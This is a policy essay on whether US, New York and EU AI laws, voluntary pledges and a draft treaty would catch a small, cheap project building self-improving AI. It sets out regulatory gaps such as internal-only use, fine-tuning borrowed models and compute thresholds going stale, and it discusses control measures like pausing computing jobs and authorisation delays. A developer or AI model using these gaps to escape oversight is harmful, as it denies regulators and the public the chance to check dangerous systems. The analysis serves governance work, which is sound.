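A seed project could stay under the American threshold without trying. A run at that threshold, 10²⁶ operations, would use half the computing in Recursive's contract with Amazon, and developers rarely spend that much of their computing on one run. Pretraining Ricursive Intelligence's Ripple-65B took about half as many operations as the European threshold, and Magic's larger run took about a sixth. A run that matched a human lifetime of learning, at 3 × 10²³ operations, would be at 3% of the European threshold and 0.3%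 of the American one.

Even above 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would require little of a start-up. Only "large" developers have to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks under it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, not counting money from investors. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have to publish a short report when they deploy a model, but the law defines deployment as making the model available to someone outside the company. A start-up that kept its seed AI to itself would mainly have to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injured someone, within 15 days.

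California's legislators acknowledged this gap, writing into the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, is slightly stricter and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As introduced, the amending bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and makes large ones file a statement of who owns them. But its fines of $1 million to $3 million apply only to large developers, so a small one that hid an incident would not face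 them. The bill also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, although a new learning method could well come from a university. The state's financial regulator can, however, add reporting rules without a new law.

Of the three laws, the EU's is the most likely to cover a small project. Recursive could easily afford a training run above 10²⁵ operations, and would then have to notify the European Commission within two weeks if it planned to sell the model in the EU. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This is the only provision in the three laws that could cover a superintelligence trained on ten chips, but the Commission could use it only if someone told it about the model.

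### Secret models and borrowed ones

A seed project might not release anything until it had finished, so it matters whether these laws cover internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes this as an open question in Europe. The Act applies to an AI system that a provider puts into service for its own use in the Union, and Pistillo thinks this normally includes internal use. But the Act exempts systems that a provider develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, points to a further exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. A project that used its AI only for AI research would have a good argument that it was exempt. If it used the AI only in California, it would not be using it in the Union.

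*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds weaknesses even in laws that clearly mention internal use. California and New York require large developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Developers send regulators summaries instead of the underlying test data, and no one independently checks the summaries. Internal systems can also change continuously, while most rules depend on having a finished version to assess. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

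A project can avoid the rules even more easily by starting from someone else's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A project that downloaded a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and added 10²⁴ of its own would therefore probably not count as one. In Europe, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If it cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit for the riskiest class of models is a third of 10²⁵ operations, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. That much computation costs about $7 million.

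Changing the software around a model uses no training computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only that software, so its improvement would not have counted toward any threshold on training computation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, does not seem to cover any start-ups either. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters (December 2026) lists six companies that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

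Computing thresholds also go out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If the computing needed falls 20-fold each year, which is MIRI's central estimate, the same reduction will take about nine months. Regulators can lower the threshold, but one low enough to cover a run of 3 × 10²³ operations would apply to anyone with $630,000 to spend.

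### How the proposals compare

Most proposals for closing these gaps work much better if the route to superintelligence stays expensive.

| Proposal | Expensive route | Cheap route |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and outside audits | Good, and possible now | Poor, because regulators don't know whom to ask |
| Thresholds based on research ability | Better than computing thresholds | Useful only for projects that regulators know about |
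| Oversight of cloud providers | Good | Very poor |
| A treaty that limits chips and research | Very good if the major powers agree | The strongest direct control, but very hard to enforce |
| Limits on what AI can access and do | Useful | Useful against some harms, but does not prevent superintelligence |
| Voluntary pacing | Small benefit | Almost no benefit |
| Preparing society | Useful | Useful, though perhaps too slow |

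Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to see how far companies have automated AI research, to develop ways of slowing an intelligence explosion, and to prepare for its effects. For the first, they suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI. These reports would be useful even if governments never acted on them, because economists need the spending figures to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration.

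Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors work today. This is practical for five companies. It could also work for the start-ups of 2026, which announce their funding and publish their results, but it would be useless against a project nobody had heard of.

They would apply the strictest rules to companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. Research ability is a better test than computing power because it is the ability that matters for recursive self-improvement. Companies already use similar thresholds in their safety policies. Pistillo quotes one from Anthropic, which a model would meet if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. A legal threshold could cover Recursive's Eureka Machine even if the company built it around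 a rented model, as long as regulators tested the whole research system.

The main difficulty is where to set the threshold. A fixed threshold will eventually cover everyone who downloads an open-weight model, because those models keep improving. If the threshold rises with the frontier, it will exempt dangerous projects that are not the most advanced. The developer also has to run the tests or let someone else run them.

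#### Watching the chips

Cloud companies are a natural place for regulators to look for small, ambitious projects. Recursive rents its chips from Amazon and Mirendil from Google, so these two providers could tell a regulator a good deal about both projects. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and procedures for pausing particular computing jobs in an emergency.

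One objection is that this would make Google a supervisor of companies that compete with it. A public authority could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the conditions for a pause and making the decision itself. The more basic problem is that, while a contract for hundreds of millions of dollars stands out, the $42,000 needed for a run of the size Byrnes expects would look like any other small customer's bill. A project could also split the work between providers or buy its own chips.

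To deal with this, MIRI's 2025 draft treaty would set much lower limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and track every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

These limits would stop today's start-ups as well as the large companies. They would also require a run of 3 × 10²³ operations to be monitored, and even one of the 2 × 10²² that Byrnes expects. But a project with ten H100s would be below the limit for clusters, so it could break the rules on training without inspectors knowing that it had the chips. The treaty therefore depends mostly on its limits on research to prevent a cheap route.

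#### Restricting research and knowledge

Those limits would be the hardest part to enforce. *Foom & Doom 1* attributes the most dangerous work to researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that he calls even discussing it a waste of time. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the restrictions did not stop it from spreading, and courts found them unconstitutional.

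A ban would also restrict a great deal of harmless research, because regulators cannot tell in advance which toy model will lead to a much more powerful kind of AI. Safety researchers would lose access to methods they need to study. To find ten chips in a basement, inspectors would need the power to search a great many basements. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse even much milder powers, for instance by slowing down every company except one it favours. A treaty that controlled research as well as chips would give governments more opportunities for such misuse.

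Byrnes also worries that public campaigns to slow AI down could win support for the research he fears most. The campaigns mostly criticise language models, so researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful can present their own work as the safer alternative. He thinks that many of these researchers sincerely believe it is safer.

It might be easier to restrict what an AI can reach than what researchers can study. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, supports this with a simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses an idea to test. With probability β it chooses the best one available, and otherwise it chooses at random. If a share r of the ideas would work, its chance of choosing a useful one is

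β + (1 − β) · r

With r at 10%, an agent with a β of 0.9 makes a useful choice 91% of the time, while one with a β of 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The more intelligent agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. In this model, its advantage cannot exceed ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however hard the task is. When Luuk added steps that required outside authorisation to a digital task, the more intelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because both agents had to wait for permission.

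The ninefold ceiling follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, under which a better agent chooses more wisely from the same list of ideas but can never invent a faster test. Inventing one is among the first things a superintelligence would try. The result about delays is more useful. If laboratories check every order for dangerous DNA, or banks hold large transfers until a person approves them, the delay slows an AI down regardless of what it cost to train. Such checks could limit the harm from a cheap superintelligence, but they would not prevent anyone from building one, because AI research takes place on computers and needs few permissions. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker in purely digital fields.

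#### Asking companies to slow down

Some companies have started to slow down voluntarily. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, report that several AI leaders joined a call in September to slow development. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or at most half a day per week of delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its decision does not bind any other company.

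Another of Amodei's measures could become more important if progress speeds up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait adds about 15% to a round of improvement that takes three months, but it triples the length of one that takes a week. However short the rounds became, the company could complete at most 26 a year, so the wait would act as the lower limit on generation time that, in Ord's analysis, prevents growth from becoming infinite. Progress could still be extremely fast, but people would have two weeks to check each model.

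None of this would slow a small project. A six-week pause by the leading company would let a project that was 15 months behind catch up by six weeks at most. That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of more careful work at the company most likely to get there first. Byrnes suggests that governments could help by stating publicly that companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. He expects this, like most governance measures, to be slightly helpful.

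### How much a cheap route should count

Even if superintelligence can be built with little compute, the first version may need a lot. The inefficient first version that Greenblatt imagined in reply to *Foom & Doom 1* would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above every current threshold. If its efficiency then improved threefold a year, the same capability would drop below the American threshold after one year and the European one after about three. If the law required the developer to tell governments about the method, they would have that time to learn what it was and decide what to do. Byrnes expects much faster improvement, so the period might last only months. Still, the possibility of such a period gives even people who mostly agree with him a reason to want good rules for large clusters.

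A low probability of a cheap route hardly weakens the case for those cost-based rules. Suppose the probability is 10%, and the rules would halve the risk on an expensive route but do nothing on a cheap one. If the two routes are equally dangerous, the rules still reduce the total risk by 45%.

However, a cheap route would probably be more dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% on the expensive route and 80% on the cheap one, the two would contribute

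0.9 × 10% = 9% and 0.1 × 80% = 8%

Nearly half the total risk would then come from a scenario with a probability of only 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why governments should not ignore the cheap route just because it is unlikely. It should not necessarily get half the effort, though, since there may be much less that anyone can do about it.

It does justify measures that cost little and help on both routes. Lawmakers could require small developers to report serious incidents, whatever their computing power, and protect employees who warn the authorities. In a secret team of 25, an employee may be the only person able to warn them. Governments could also set up a confidential office for teams that discover a much cheaper method and do not know whom to tell. They could fund research into aligning AI that is not a language model, which can be done without finding the people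 who will build it.

Searching for small clusters or banning broad areas of research is much harder to justify now. Such measures would certainly harm science and civil liberties, and their benefit would depend on a method no one has discovered and on enforcement that might not work. The balance would change if a small system, trained with little computing power, began to do valuable intellectual work that the best language models could not. That would be a reason to restrict publication of the method and control who could run it.

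Governments would have to agree on these emergency powers and their limits before any such system appeared. New York's law will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it, and Byrnes expects at most two years between the first impressive result and superintelligence.
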